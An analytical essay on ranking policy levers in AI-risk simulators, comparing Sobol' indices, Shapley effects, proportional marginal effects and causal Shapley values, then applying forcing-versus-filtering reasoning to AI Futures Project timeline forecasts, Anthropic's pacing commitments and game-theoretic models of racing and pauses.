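The network supports fewer kinds of inference than its diagram suggests. Murray and colleagues warn that it cannot support arbitrary inference, such as finding the chance of success at one attack step given success at another. The experts considered each step only for attacks that had succeeded at the previous one. Their estimates are enough to compute the overall probability of success, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether, but they don't show how success at one step relates to success at another in other cases.

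SaferAI's models also leave out the links between the four main factors. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that they do not measure how the number of actors varies with the probability of success, although more people would presumably attempt an attack that was more likely to work. Suppose that AI doubles the probability of success and that the higher profits then draw in 1.5 times as many actors. The Shapley calculation gives success 63% of the credit and actors 37%, and returning the success probability to its baseline appears to cut the risk by 50%. But the extra actors would then leave too, so the true cut would be 67%. Holding the number of actors fixed hides part of the effect, just as adjusting for a slowdown in AI development hid the effect of the treaty.

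Defenders respond as well. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modelled this in similar detail, and explain that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. If police action halved the number of ransomware groups, the model would show risk falling by half. If companies then relaxed their defences and attacks succeeded a fifth more often, risk would fall by only 40%.

Fabien, a commenter on the forum post, argued that attacks could multiply once they became very profitable and that companies losing too much money would improve their defences. He also suspected that experts would give better estimates if SaferAI asked them for the total damage. SaferAI answered that experts can reason more easily about narrow questions, and that a single total would not show where the risk came from. It said that copulas, which are functions that join separate probability distributions,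 could represent the dependencies, but experts would then have to estimate more parameters.

A copula would improve the estimate of total risk but would not be enough to rank levers. It represents the tendency of success and the number of actors to rise together, but doesn't specify which would respond if someone changed the other. To rank levers, the modeller has to write a line of code that computes the number of actors from the chance of success, and keep that line running when forcing the chance of success to a new value.

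## Variance and Shapley rankings when inputs are dependent

SaferAI's models leave out the links between their main factors. The treaty simulator includes one, since hard alignment makes a treaty more likely. The usual variance indices are harder to interpret when inputs depend on one another. In engineering, Palar and colleagues list highly correlated inputs among the features of simulations that explanation methods often struggle with. The treaty simulator is small enough to compute every index exactly and compare it with the effects of forcing the levers. Forcing the treaty cuts the risk by 9.9 points, and forcing the research programme cuts it by 4.5.

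### Indices for the treaty simulator

Take as the output the risk that the program computes in each run, before the final draw decides whether catastrophe follows. The inputs are the difficulty of alignment, the treaty and the programme. Leaving out the incident for now, there are eight kinds of run:

| Runs | Share of all runs | Risk without programme | Risk with programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard, treaty | 25% | 30% | 24% |
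| Alignment hard, no treaty | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Alignment easy, treaty | 10% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Alignment easy, no treaty | 40% | 5% | 4% |

Half of the runs in each row have the programme. The average risk is 0.2007 and its variance is 0.0303.

The first-order index needs the average risk at each value of an input. For an input with two values, the variance of those averages is p(1 − p) times the square of the gap between them, where p is the share of runs with the first value:

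```
alignment:  0.3600 if hard, 0.0414 if easy     0.25   × 0.3186² = 0.02538    83.7%
treaty:     0.2006 with,    0.2008 without     0.2275 × 0.0002² = 0.00000     0.0%
programme:  0.1784 with,    0.2230 without     0.25   × 0.0446² = 0.00050     1.6%
```

An input's total index is the average variance that remains when the other two inputs are known, as a share of the total variance. Consider the treaty when there is no programme. If alignment is hard, half of the runs have a treaty and it changes the risk by 20 points, so the variance is 0.25 × 0.20² = 0.01. If alignment is easy, a fifth of the runs have one and it changes the risk by 2 points, so the variance is 0.16 × 0.02² = 0.000064. The average is 0.00503. The programme multiplies the variance by 0.8² in half of the runs, so the average over all runs is 0.82 × 0.00503 = 0.00413, or 13.6% of the total. The same method gives 98.4% for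 alignment and 2.8% for the programme.

The treaty's first-order index vanishes because the index, like the filter, compares runs that happen to have a treaty with runs that don't, and the confounding cancels the treaty's benefit. Stronger confounding would make the index rise again, as it does to 4.5% under the earlier signing rule that made the treaty look dangerous. A variance has no sign, so a table of indices doesn't show that the association is now the opposite of the treaty's real effect.

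The total index does better here because it holds alignment fixed, which blocks the back-door path. It ranks the treaty above the programme, as forcing does. But it also depends on how much governments' decisions vary among runs with the same difficulty. If governments signed in every hard run and in no easy one, the difficulty would determine whether there was a treaty, and the treaty's total index would be zero, even though forcing the treaty would still cut the risk by 9.9 points.

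Borgonovo's delta index fails in a different way. All eight kinds of run have different risks, so the treaty changes the output's distribution even though it doesn't change the average. This also means that the index measures only how evenly each input splits the runs. The treaty scores 0.455, while alignment and the programme both score 0.5, so the programme, which has a small effect, ties with alignment, which matters most.

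### Why the shares no longer add up

The first-order indices add up to about 85% and the total indices to about 115%. In the Carlsmith model, whose premises were independent, the first-order sum fell short of 100% because of interactions. In this model, confounding accounts for some of the shortfall. If governments still sign in 35% of runs, but by a draw that is independent of alignment, the first-order indices become 86.6%, 6.4% and 1.6%. These add up to about 95%, so interactions explain about 5% of the variance in that version.

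Dependence can also push the first-order sum above 100%. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, consider a model whose output simply equals its first input, Y = X_1. A second input, X_2, has correlation ρ with the first but plays no part in the model. Both are normally distributed with variance 1. The indices are

```
              first-order    total
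X_1               1          1 − ρ²
X_2               ρ²         0
```

If ρ is 0.9, the first-order indices add up to 181% and the total indices to 19%. Each first-order index is larger than the matching total index, which can't happen with independent inputs. An analyst can learn a great deal about Y from X_2 alone, but learns nothing more from X_2 if they already know X_1.

The Monte Carlo shortcut for computing the indices also fails when inputs are dependent, because it swaps single columns between two tables of draws. In the treaty simulator, a swap would pair one run's treaty with another run's alignment, producing combinations in proportions that the program never produces. Since there are only eight kinds of run, the analyst can compute the indices by grouping the saved runs instead.

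### Shapley effects

Shapley values restore a sum of 100%. The statistician Art Owen proposed them for variance in 2014, for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum, in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, took up the idea because the first-order and total indices may fail to sum to the variance, and they recommended it for dependent inputs too. The value of a set of inputs is the share of the variance explained by knowing all of them:

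```
v(K) = Var( E[Y | X_K] ) / Var(Y)
```

For the treaty simulator, the values are:

| Known inputs | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 83.7% |
| Treaty | 0.0% |
| Programme | 1.6% |
| Alignment and treaty | 97.2% |
| Alignment and programme | 86.4% |
| Treaty and programme | 1.6% |
| All three | 100% |

There are six orders in which to add the inputs. The treaty adds nothing in the three where it comes before alignment. It adds 13.4% when it comes straight after alignment with the programme still to come, and 13.6% in the two orders where it comes last. The average of the six is 6.8%. The full set of results is:

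| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 83.7% | 98.4% | 91.0% |
| Treaty | 0.0% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| Programme | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

An input's Shapley effect is guaranteed to lie between its first-order and total Sobol' indices only when the inputs are independent. Iooss and Prieur give an example, Y = X_1 + X_2 X_3 with X_1 and X_3 correlated, in which the Shapley effect of X_3 exceeds both of its indices when the correlation is between about 0.65 and 0.77.

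*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) compares Shapley effects with an older method that extends Hoeffding's decomposition to dependent inputs. The older method can give an input negative importance, which would rank it below an input that the model doesn't use. It also fails if some combinations of values never occur, as in a simulator where governments never signed without an incident. Shapley effects are never negative, and they exist no matter which combinations are missing.

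All three measures rank alignment first by a wide margin, mainly because hard alignment multiplies the risk by ten, far more than either lever changes it. Confounding matters less, since alignment's Shapley effect is still 89.3% if governments sign at random. Nobody can set alignment, but deleting it from the finished table doesn't settle the order of the levers. The first-order index ranks the programme first, and the other two measures rank the treaty first.

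### Credit for an input the model never uses

The example with Y = X_1 shows a weakness of Shapley effects. If X_2 comes first in the order, it explains ρ² of the variance, and if it comes second, it adds nothing:

```
X_2:  (ρ² + 0) / 2         = ρ²/2
X_1:  (1 + (1 − ρ²)) / 2   = 1 − ρ²/2
```

The model never uses X_2, but X_2 receives 40.5% of the variance at ρ = 0.9. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers call this "Shapley's joke".

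Owen and Prieur consider inputs that determine each other exactly, and find it reasonable to give them equal credit because the output is a function of either one alone. Equal credit makes sense for someone choosing which of two quantities to measure, but it would mislead someone choosing which to change, since changing X_2 by itself does nothing.

The same thing happens in the treaty simulator if the analyst adds the incident as a fourth input. The line that computes the risk uses only alignment, the treaty and the programme, yet the incident's Shapley effect is 12.4%, more than the treaty's, which is now 7.6%. Most of the incident's share arises because the incident is evidence that alignment is hard.

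Herin and colleagues propose a different average. They start from the total index of each set of inputs, which is the variance that remains when everything outside the set is known. They then average over all orders, as Shapley did, but give an order more weight if the sets it builds up have small total indices:

```
weight of an order ∝ 1 / product of the total indices of its first 1, 2, ..., d inputs
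```

If one input has a total index of zero, the orders that begin with it receive all the weight, and in those orders it contributes nothing. Herin and colleagues handle the division by zero as a limit, and prove that an input gets a share of zero if the model's output can be computed without it. They call the shares proportional marginal effects. In the treaty simulator, alignment gets 85.4%, the treaty 11.8%, the programme 2.8% and the incident zero. The other three shares are the same whether or not the analyst includes the incident.

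The new weights also divide credit differently among inputs that the model uses. If two inputs are almost perfectly correlated and one has a far larger coefficient, Shapley effects split the credit roughly equally, while proportional marginal effects give nearly all of it to the input with the larger coefficient. Herin and colleagues recommend using the two measures together. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) applies both to a model of organ radiation doses from CT scans.

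Neither measure is causal. The incident gets a proportional marginal effect of zero because the risk can be calculated without it, but forcing an incident to happen lowers the risk by 5 points compared with forcing none. Alignment still ranks first.

### Three ways to leave an input out

Machine-learning researchers have argued about a closely related problem since 2017, when Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, a popular tool that uses Shapley values to explain single predictions. A model f gives a prediction for one case x, and the analyst wants to divide the gap between that prediction and the average one among the case's features. To do so, the analyst has to decide what f would give if only some of the features, the set K, were known. There are three main proposals:

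```
conditional:  v(K) = E[ f(X) | X_K = x_K ]
marginal:     v(K) = E[ f(x_K, X_rest) ],  with X_rest drawn as if x_K were unknown
causal:       v(K) = E[ f(X) | do(X_K = x_K) ]
```

The three rules give different credit to the incident in the treaty simulator. The average risk is 20.1% over all runs and 28.0% among runs with an incident, so under the conditional rule the incident gets credit for raising the risk by 8.0 points. Under the marginal rule, the modeller changes the incident's value and leaves everything else as drawn. The risk line doesn't use the incident, so the credit is zero. Under the causal rule, the modeller forces an incident and lets governments respond. The risk falls to 18.8%, so the incident gets credit for a reduction of 1.3 points.

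Supporters of the conditional rule point out that the marginal rule can feed impossible cases to the model. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a driving licence held by someone under 16. Training data from real people contain no such cases, so the model's predictions for them, and any average that includes those predictions, may be worthless. Some researchers therefore prefer conditional values for exploring relationships in the data and marginal values for explaining the model.

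Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal rule with a simple example. Two features are each 0 or 1 and always agree, and the model returns the first. When both are 1, the prediction is half a point above average. The marginal rule gives the whole half point to the first feature, while the conditional rule gives each feature a quarter of a point, even though the model does not use the second. The conditional result does not violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function and not to the model. Under the conditional rule, knowing the second feature has value because it reveals the first.

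Janzing and colleagues argue more broadly that a model's inputs cause its output, however the real things those inputs describe affect one another. An analyst can set one input and leave the others alone, so forcing an input amounts to marginal averaging. SHAP's creators had proposed the conditional rule and used the marginal one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal rule was the right one, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional rule made it worse.

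Rozenfeld reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. With two features, the conditional values are the average of two sets of causal values, one calculated on the assumption that the first feature causes the second and the other on the assumption that the second causes the first. The two assumptions can't both hold in a model without feedback, and neither holds if a common cause explains the correlation. Rozenfeld regards the impossible cases as a practical problem that better data or better extrapolation might ease.

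Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that the marginal rule counts only direct effects. They imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature but in practice relies only on the temperature. The marginal rule gives the same explanation for two 13-degree days, one in autumn and one in winter, even though 13 degrees is cool for autumn and mild for winter. The causal rule gives the season credit for affecting rentals through the temperature.

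If the features are independent, all three rules agree. In the bicycle example, the causal and conditional values agree because the season causes the temperature. If the temperature caused the season, or if some third factor caused both, the causal values would equal the marginal ones.

The objection about impossible cases is weaker for a simulator than for a trained model, because the simulator's author has written a rule for every combination of inputs. The rule may still be careless for combinations the author never expected, such as a treaty signed without any alarm. The objection about indirect effects is more serious. In the variant where the treaty works only by slowing AI companies down, the risk line uses the slowdown and not the treaty, so the marginal rule gives the treaty no credit, however much it reduces the risk. The causal rule avoids this error, and Bucur (2025), a co-author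 of *Causal Shapley Values*, still recommends it for explaining the process that generated the data.

### Credit for the treaty and the programme

Return to the original simulator and consider a run with both levers on. The analyst wants to divide the gap between its expected risk and the average risk between the treaty and the programme, with alignment left to vary. The four values needed are:

| What is known or forced | Conditional | Causal |
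|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.07% | 20.07% |
| Treaty | 20.06% | 14.85% |
| Programme | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| Treaty and programme | 17.83% | 13.20% |

The marginal rule gives the same numbers as the causal one, because the treaty and the programme don't affect any other input to the risk line. Averaging over the two orders gives the causal credits:

```
treaty:     ½ × [ (20.07 − 14.85) + (17.84 − 13.20) ] = 4.9 points
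programme:  ½ × [ (20.07 − 17.84) + (14.85 − 13.20) ] = 1.9 points
```

The same calculation with the conditional values gives the treaty 0.01 points and the programme 2.2. Both calculations satisfy Shapley's axioms, but they rank the two levers in opposite orders.

The causal credits are about half the size of the forced effects because the average run is a strange starting point for a decision. It already contains 35% of a treaty and half of a programme. A government is more likely to be comparing a world with both levers off to one with both on. Forcing gives a risk of 27.5% with neither, 16.5% with the treaty alone, 22.0% with the programme alone and 13.2% with both:

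```
treaty:     ½ × [ (27.5 − 16.5) + (22.0 − 13.2) ] = 9.9 points
programme:  ½ × [ (27.5 − 22.0) + (16.5 − 13.2) ] = 4.4 points
```

The choice of starting point can also change the ranking. Suppose that governments sign the treaty in 90% of runs, whatever happens. With the average run as the starting point, the treaty's credit falls to 0.9 points, because the average already includes most of its benefit, while the programme's credit is 1.7. With both levers off as the starting point, the credits are still 9.9 for the treaty and 4.4 for the programme.

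A government that has to choose one lever can compare 16.5% with 22.0% directly and doesn't need Shapley values. If the treaty is already in force, the programme is worth 3.3 points, not the 4.4 given by averaging over orders. Shapley values are more useful for describing how a package of many levers achieves its result, because a list of every combination would be unreadable.

### Computing the causal values

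In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) derive Shapley values based on forcing, which they call do-Shapley values, from properties that a measure of causal contribution ought to have. They apply the method to the outcome itself, whereas Heskes and colleagues explain a model's prediction of the outcome. In a simulator the two are the same, because the program generates the outcome.

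The obstacle is that d variables give 2^d sets of variables to force, or about a million sets for 20 variables. Many of these are redundant. In the treaty simulator, an incident affects the risk only by changing the chance of a treaty, so once the modeller has forced the treaty, forcing the incident too makes no difference. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) used this kind of redundancy to avoid running the model twice for the same answer.

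In 2026, Witter and colleagues turned it into an exact method. Their algorithm starts with the set of all variables and works downwards, using the causal diagram to find groups of sets that must give the same result. It evaluates one set per group, then calculates each result's weight in the Shapley formula. Its running time is proportional to the number of groups. With alignment, the incident, the treaty and the programme as variables, there are 12 groups instead of 16 sets, which saves little. Ten variables in a single chain, each affecting only the next, give 11 groups (including the one where nothing is forced) instead of 1,024 sets. The method saves nothing in the worst case, where every variable affects the outcome directly.

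Witter and colleagues also consider analysts who have only data and a causal diagram. They prove that if the data are enough to determine the effect of forcing each variable on its own, the data are also enough to determine the effect of forcing any combination of variables. The owner of a simulator can force any combination directly, so needs only the faster calculation.

### Dividing the variance among the random draws

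Another method avoids dependent inputs altogether. Alignment and the treaty are correlated, but the random draws behind them are independent. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) proposes writing the output as a function of the draws alone and dividing its variance among them with Shapley values. Each variable gets its own draw's share, called its intrinsic causal contribution.

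They explain the idea with three trains. A delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. Forcing B to arrive on time would show how much B's delays matter to C, including those caused by A. B's intrinsic contribution includes only the delay that B adds. A railway manager looking for the source of a problem might well prefer the intrinsic contribution, since B's staff can't do much about A's delays.

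In the treaty simulator, the draws behind the four variables give these shares:

| Source of the randomness | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| How hard alignment is | 87.2% |
| Governments' decision, given whether an incident occurred | 8.0% |
| Whether an incident occurs, given how hard alignment is | 2.6% |
| Whether the programme gets its funding | 2.2% |

The treaty's own draw explains 5.0% of the variance even when nothing else is known, whereas the treaty itself explained none. The draw doesn't depend on alignment, so confounding can't hide its effect. These shares have a causal interpretation, which Janzing and colleagues describe as a gentler kind of intervention. The modeller runs the treaty's line as usual, with the incident history it would have had, but gives it a fresh random draw instead of overwriting it with a constant.

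The shares depend on how the modeller wrote each line. Without an incident, governments sign if u_T is below 0.1. A modeller could instead have them sign if u_T is above 0.9. The probabilities would be the same, and nobody could detect the change from any table of runs. But the share for governments' decision would fall from 8.0% to 7.3%, and the share for the incident would rise from 2.6% to 3.3%. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find this dependence worrying, but argue that it can be desirable.

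The method identifies where uncertainty enters the system, which is different from predicting what would happen if someone changed a variable. Janzing and colleagues draw the same distinction for the railway. They suggest that a long average delay is a fault in the timetable, while a highly variable delay points to problems in running the trains. Ranking levers by how much they lower the average risk is closer to fixing the timetable. If governments signed after every incident and never otherwise, their own random draw would explain none of the variance, but forcing the treaty would still cut the risk by 9.9 points.

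## Forcing a slowdown in the AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit group of forecasters, known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. Its simulator computes dates rather than the probability of a catastrophe. The project forces a slowdown in the simulator to estimate how much time a pause or a regulation would add. The simulator also produces a correlation that a reader could easily mistake for the effect of a delay.

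The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows a leading AI company through three stages. In the first, AI systems take over coding. The model extrapolates the length of the coding tasks they can complete, a trend that the testing organisation METR tracks, until they could replace the company's whole coding staff. The project calls a system at this point an Automated Coder. In the second stage, AI systems get better at research taste, which means choosing good directions and experiments, until a Superhuman AI Researcher makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI systems improve themselves. They match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI) and may go on to superintelligence. Greatly simplified, the program is a loop:

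```
each time step:
    research          = f(experiment compute, human staff, coding skill, research taste)
    software          = software + gains from research, which get harder to find
    effective_compute = training compute × software
    coding skill, research taste = g(effective_compute)
```

The main parameters include the task length that corresponds to full automation of coding, how fast research taste improves, how fast new ideas become harder to find, and how fast computing power and staff grow. Data support only some of the values, and the rest are the forecasters' guesses. The program draws the parameters at random for each run, but some are correlated. The forecasters specified that coding skill and research taste tend to improve quickly in the same runs.

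The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Early in the year, it reported that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation requires, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. These revisions are a form of conditioning, because the forecasters learned something about the parameters and nobody intervened to change them.

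Other comparisons in the 2025 post force changes in the model, and none is variance-based. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating trend in task length with a steady exponential one delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. He doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed in this comparison, because someone who believed in the steady trend would also interpret long tasks differently. The project also split a five-year difference between its old and new models into about two years from weaker effects of early automation and about one year each from new parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute. This split comes from a series of forced changes and can depend on their order.

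### Early arrivals and fast takeoffs

The project also filtered its runs, keeping those in which a superhuman coder (a milestone close to the Automated Coder) arrived in 2027. It measured how explosive a takeoff would be with a ratio *b*, which is how long each doubling of the AI-driven research speed-up takes relative to the one before, counting only improvements in research taste. If *b* is below 1, the doublings get shorter. In 17% of all runs and 35% of the filtered runs, *b* was below about 0.7, the typical value in the project's older and more aggressive model.

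A reader might conclude that delaying the coder would make a fast takeoff less likely. But the arrival date and the speed of takeoff are both outputs, and they have causes in common. The AI Futures Project explains that some parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after the coder arrives, and that the correlation built into the draws adds to the link. Some made-up numbers reproduce the project's two percentages:

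| | AI learns quickly | AI learns slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the coder arrives in 2027 | 35% | 5% |
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 45% | 5% |

Fast takeoffs occur in 17% of these runs. They occur in 35% of the runs with a 2027 arrival, because AI learns quickly in 75% of those runs, and in 14% of the runs with a later arrival. Suppose a law postpones every 2027 arrival by a year. The law doesn't change how quickly AI learns, so fast takeoffs still occur in 17% of all runs and in 35% of the delayed ones.

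In the project's model, *b* depends only on parameters the program draws at the start of a run, so no delay can change it. A delay could still change the length of the takeoff, because computing power keeps growing during the delay. Kokotajlo was unsure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together, and suspected that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated. If so, forcing a delay could speed up the takeoff, the opposite of what the filter suggests. A forecaster who sees a superhuman coder arrive in 2027, and who accepts the model's built-in correlation, should still expect a faster takeoff than before.

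### Why six weeks became three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this figure from the AI Futures Project's model was slightly too low.

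The estimate assumes a forced six-week delay to the start of one pretraining run, while the rest of the company's research and development continues. In most of the project's simulations, the majority of progress comes from better software, and researchers can keep improving software with the models and chips they already have. When the delayed run starts, it benefits from six more weeks of that work. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers. For example, if the new model would have made research 6% faster (a figure chosen to match the estimate), the company would lose about 2.5 days of progress over the 42 days without it. Stopping all research for six weeks would set the company back by close to the full 42 days.

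Anthropic also promised a waiting period. In the terms that Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes, the company will not use a new frontier model for research on improving future models during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei proposed a period of 60 to 90 days as a rule for the industry. Lifland gives these median delays:

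| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The 14-day waiting period is a third as long as the six weeks, but it causes several times as much delay because it applies to every new model. Each wait leaves the research to slightly weaker AI systems, so the lost time accumulates. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They stress that these effects are small, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

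An effect of two or three days is also hard to measure in a simulation whose arrival dates span years. If those dates have a standard deviation of one year, the difference between the averages of two independent batches of 10,000 runs has a standard error of about five days. At that sample size, the modeller needs common random numbers to detect the effect.

Days of delay may also be the wrong unit. Häggström compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. If he is right, ranking policies by days gained is a poor way to tell which of them prevents a catastrophe. To rank them by risk, a modeller has to add a line that calculates how delay affects safety.

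### From delay to risk

The project's own proposal for a much longer slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the scenario, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

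*How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 companion post about American regulation, gives a numerical example of what a slowdown might achieve. Under the post's safety-case regime, outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is running, and the government sets a maximum. In the example, the step from Automated Coder to TED-AI takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The regime lowers that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offers the numbers only as an illustration. With three companies, it equates 40% with an average risk of about 1% a month. The arithmetic works if each company runs a 1% risk every month for 18 months, which gives a total risk of 42%. If the regime stretched the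 takeoff to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calibrated two papers to this example in November 2026. Both use the same model of risk:

```
monthly hazard = (danger of the current capability level
                  + danger of the current speed of progress) × exp(−S)
probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−total hazard over the takeoff)
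```

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows every month. A slowdown gives researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each level of capability, but it also keeps AI at each level for more months.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each wants to win a commercial prize by arriving early, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. When they race, they devote 50% to capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk is 75%. Under the common rule that would maximise their joint profits, they devote 0.06%, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a rival country six months behind the leader and examines how long a mutual pause can last. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the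 longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheated could catch up. In the main example, the two countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating until month 18.9.

### Specifying the intervention

Before comparing levers, a modeller has to specify what each intervention does to the program. A hard intervention forces the treaty to happen, while a soft one, such as a diplomatic campaign, changes the odds of a treaty but still lets them depend on earlier events. Suppose one campaign raises the chance of a treaty after an incident from 60% to 80%, and another raises the chance without an incident from 10% to 30%. Each increases the share of runs with a treaty from 35% to 45%. But the first lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.5, because incidents are more common when alignment is hard, which is also when a treaty does the most good. A modeller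 can't find this difference by forcing the treaty in every run.

The AI Futures Project proposes both a hard and a soft rule. The hard rule would make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. The soft rule would let companies use AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, so the AI available for research would keep improving, but with a nine-month lag. The soft rule has larger effects where takeoff is fast. Compared with the hard rule, it allows faster progress early in the takeoff and slower progress later, so its rank depends on when the danger comes.

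The strength of an intervention can matter as much as its target. Forcing the treaty fully on instead of off cuts the risk by 9.9 points, compared with 4.5 for the research programme. But a foreign ministry can't guarantee a treaty, while a government may be able to guarantee the programme's funding. Starting from the average run, guaranteed funding cuts the risk by 2.2 points and the better campaign for the treaty cuts it by 1.5, so the programme ranks first. Gan's comparison of ways to slow the rival country is another example. Cutting the rival's own research speed by 10% and cutting the flow of ideas from the leader by 10% each add about 0.6 months to the time the rival needs to catch up. In the main comparison, however, he cuts the rival's research speed by 25%, which adds 1.5 months, and halves the flow of ideas, which adds 2.9. Cutting the flow of ideas has the larger effect there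 largely because he cut it by twice as much.

The ranking also depends on how many companies change. If only one of the three companies in Gan's race adopts the 0.06% share, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three adopt it. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, brings the risk to 54%, so this requirement ranks above restraint by one company but far below restraint by all three.

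Part of the fall to 57% comes from the two rivals, who respond by cutting their own research from 50% to 35%. If the modeller held their research at 50%, the risk would be about 61%. Reactions can also weaken a policy. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their old speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the companies race faster once the danger is lower, so the risk ends up at 66%.

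Adding a foreign rival can reverse the sign of an effect. On the leading country's own frontier, a monthly limit on risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a rule that research must use older models lowers it to 68%. Gan then lets the rival race at full speed and counts catastrophes in either country:

| Policy in the leading country | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries run to the end |
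|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% on capabilities, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% on capabilities, 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

The risk limit and the older-model rule do harm here because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, which lets the rival catch up when AI is most dangerous. The rival learns from the leader's progress but otherwise follows a fixed path, so the table reflects only part of how it would react to a slowdown. The AI Futures Project suggests that China might slow down too, because it also wants AI development to be safe or because it would have less American technology to copy.

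The columns differ only in what happens after one country finishes its takeoff. If that country's AI can somehow end the danger everywhere, the pause does best, followed by the policy with 5% on capabilities and then the one with 0.85%. If the other country's takeoff continues, the ranking is reversed.

Cost can change the ranking again. Suppose the better diplomatic campaign costs $100 million and lowers the risk by 1.5 points, while the research programme costs $1 billion and lowers it by 2 points. The campaign is better value, at 1.5 points per $100 million against 0.2 for the programme. But a government can't get ten times the effect by spending ten times as much on the campaign, so one with $1 billion to spend on a single policy should still choose the programme. Gan's comparison of ways to slow the rival leaves out both cost and feasibility.

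### When an assumption comes back as a result

Both of Gan's papers need a number for how quickly safety research reduces danger. No data provide it, so Gan chose the value that makes a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff cut the risk from 75% to 40%. That lowers total hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, or by 63%. In the fitted model, a year of safety research then cuts the hazard at every later capability level by 64%, nearly the same amount. The model's result that long delays make AI much safer is therefore largely a restatement of this assumption. Gan reports that if nothing were learned from safety research, delay would only add months of exposure, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

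Gan also applied the 40% to a different policy. The AI Futures Project had given it as the risk under a safety-case regime, which would not only slow companies down but also, for example, reward them for using safer designs and for withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. Gan assigned the figure to a pause, and states that this is a modelling assumption. In the global comparison, the pause then ranks first if the first country to finish ends the danger. The monthly limit on risk, the policy most like a safety-case regime, ranks last, with a risk of 97%.

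That reversal reflects a real disagreement about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown to come late in the takeoff, when each month is most dangerous and AI systems can help most with safety research. It considers fixed shares of computing power worse because they gain most of their time early. Fixed shares do better in Gan's simulation for almost the same reason, since a leader that slows down late faces its rival at the most dangerous point. The project's example avoids this problem by assuming the regime keeps the United States ahead of China. In Gan's simulation, the leader also stays ahead under the risk limit, but at one point by only a month and a half.

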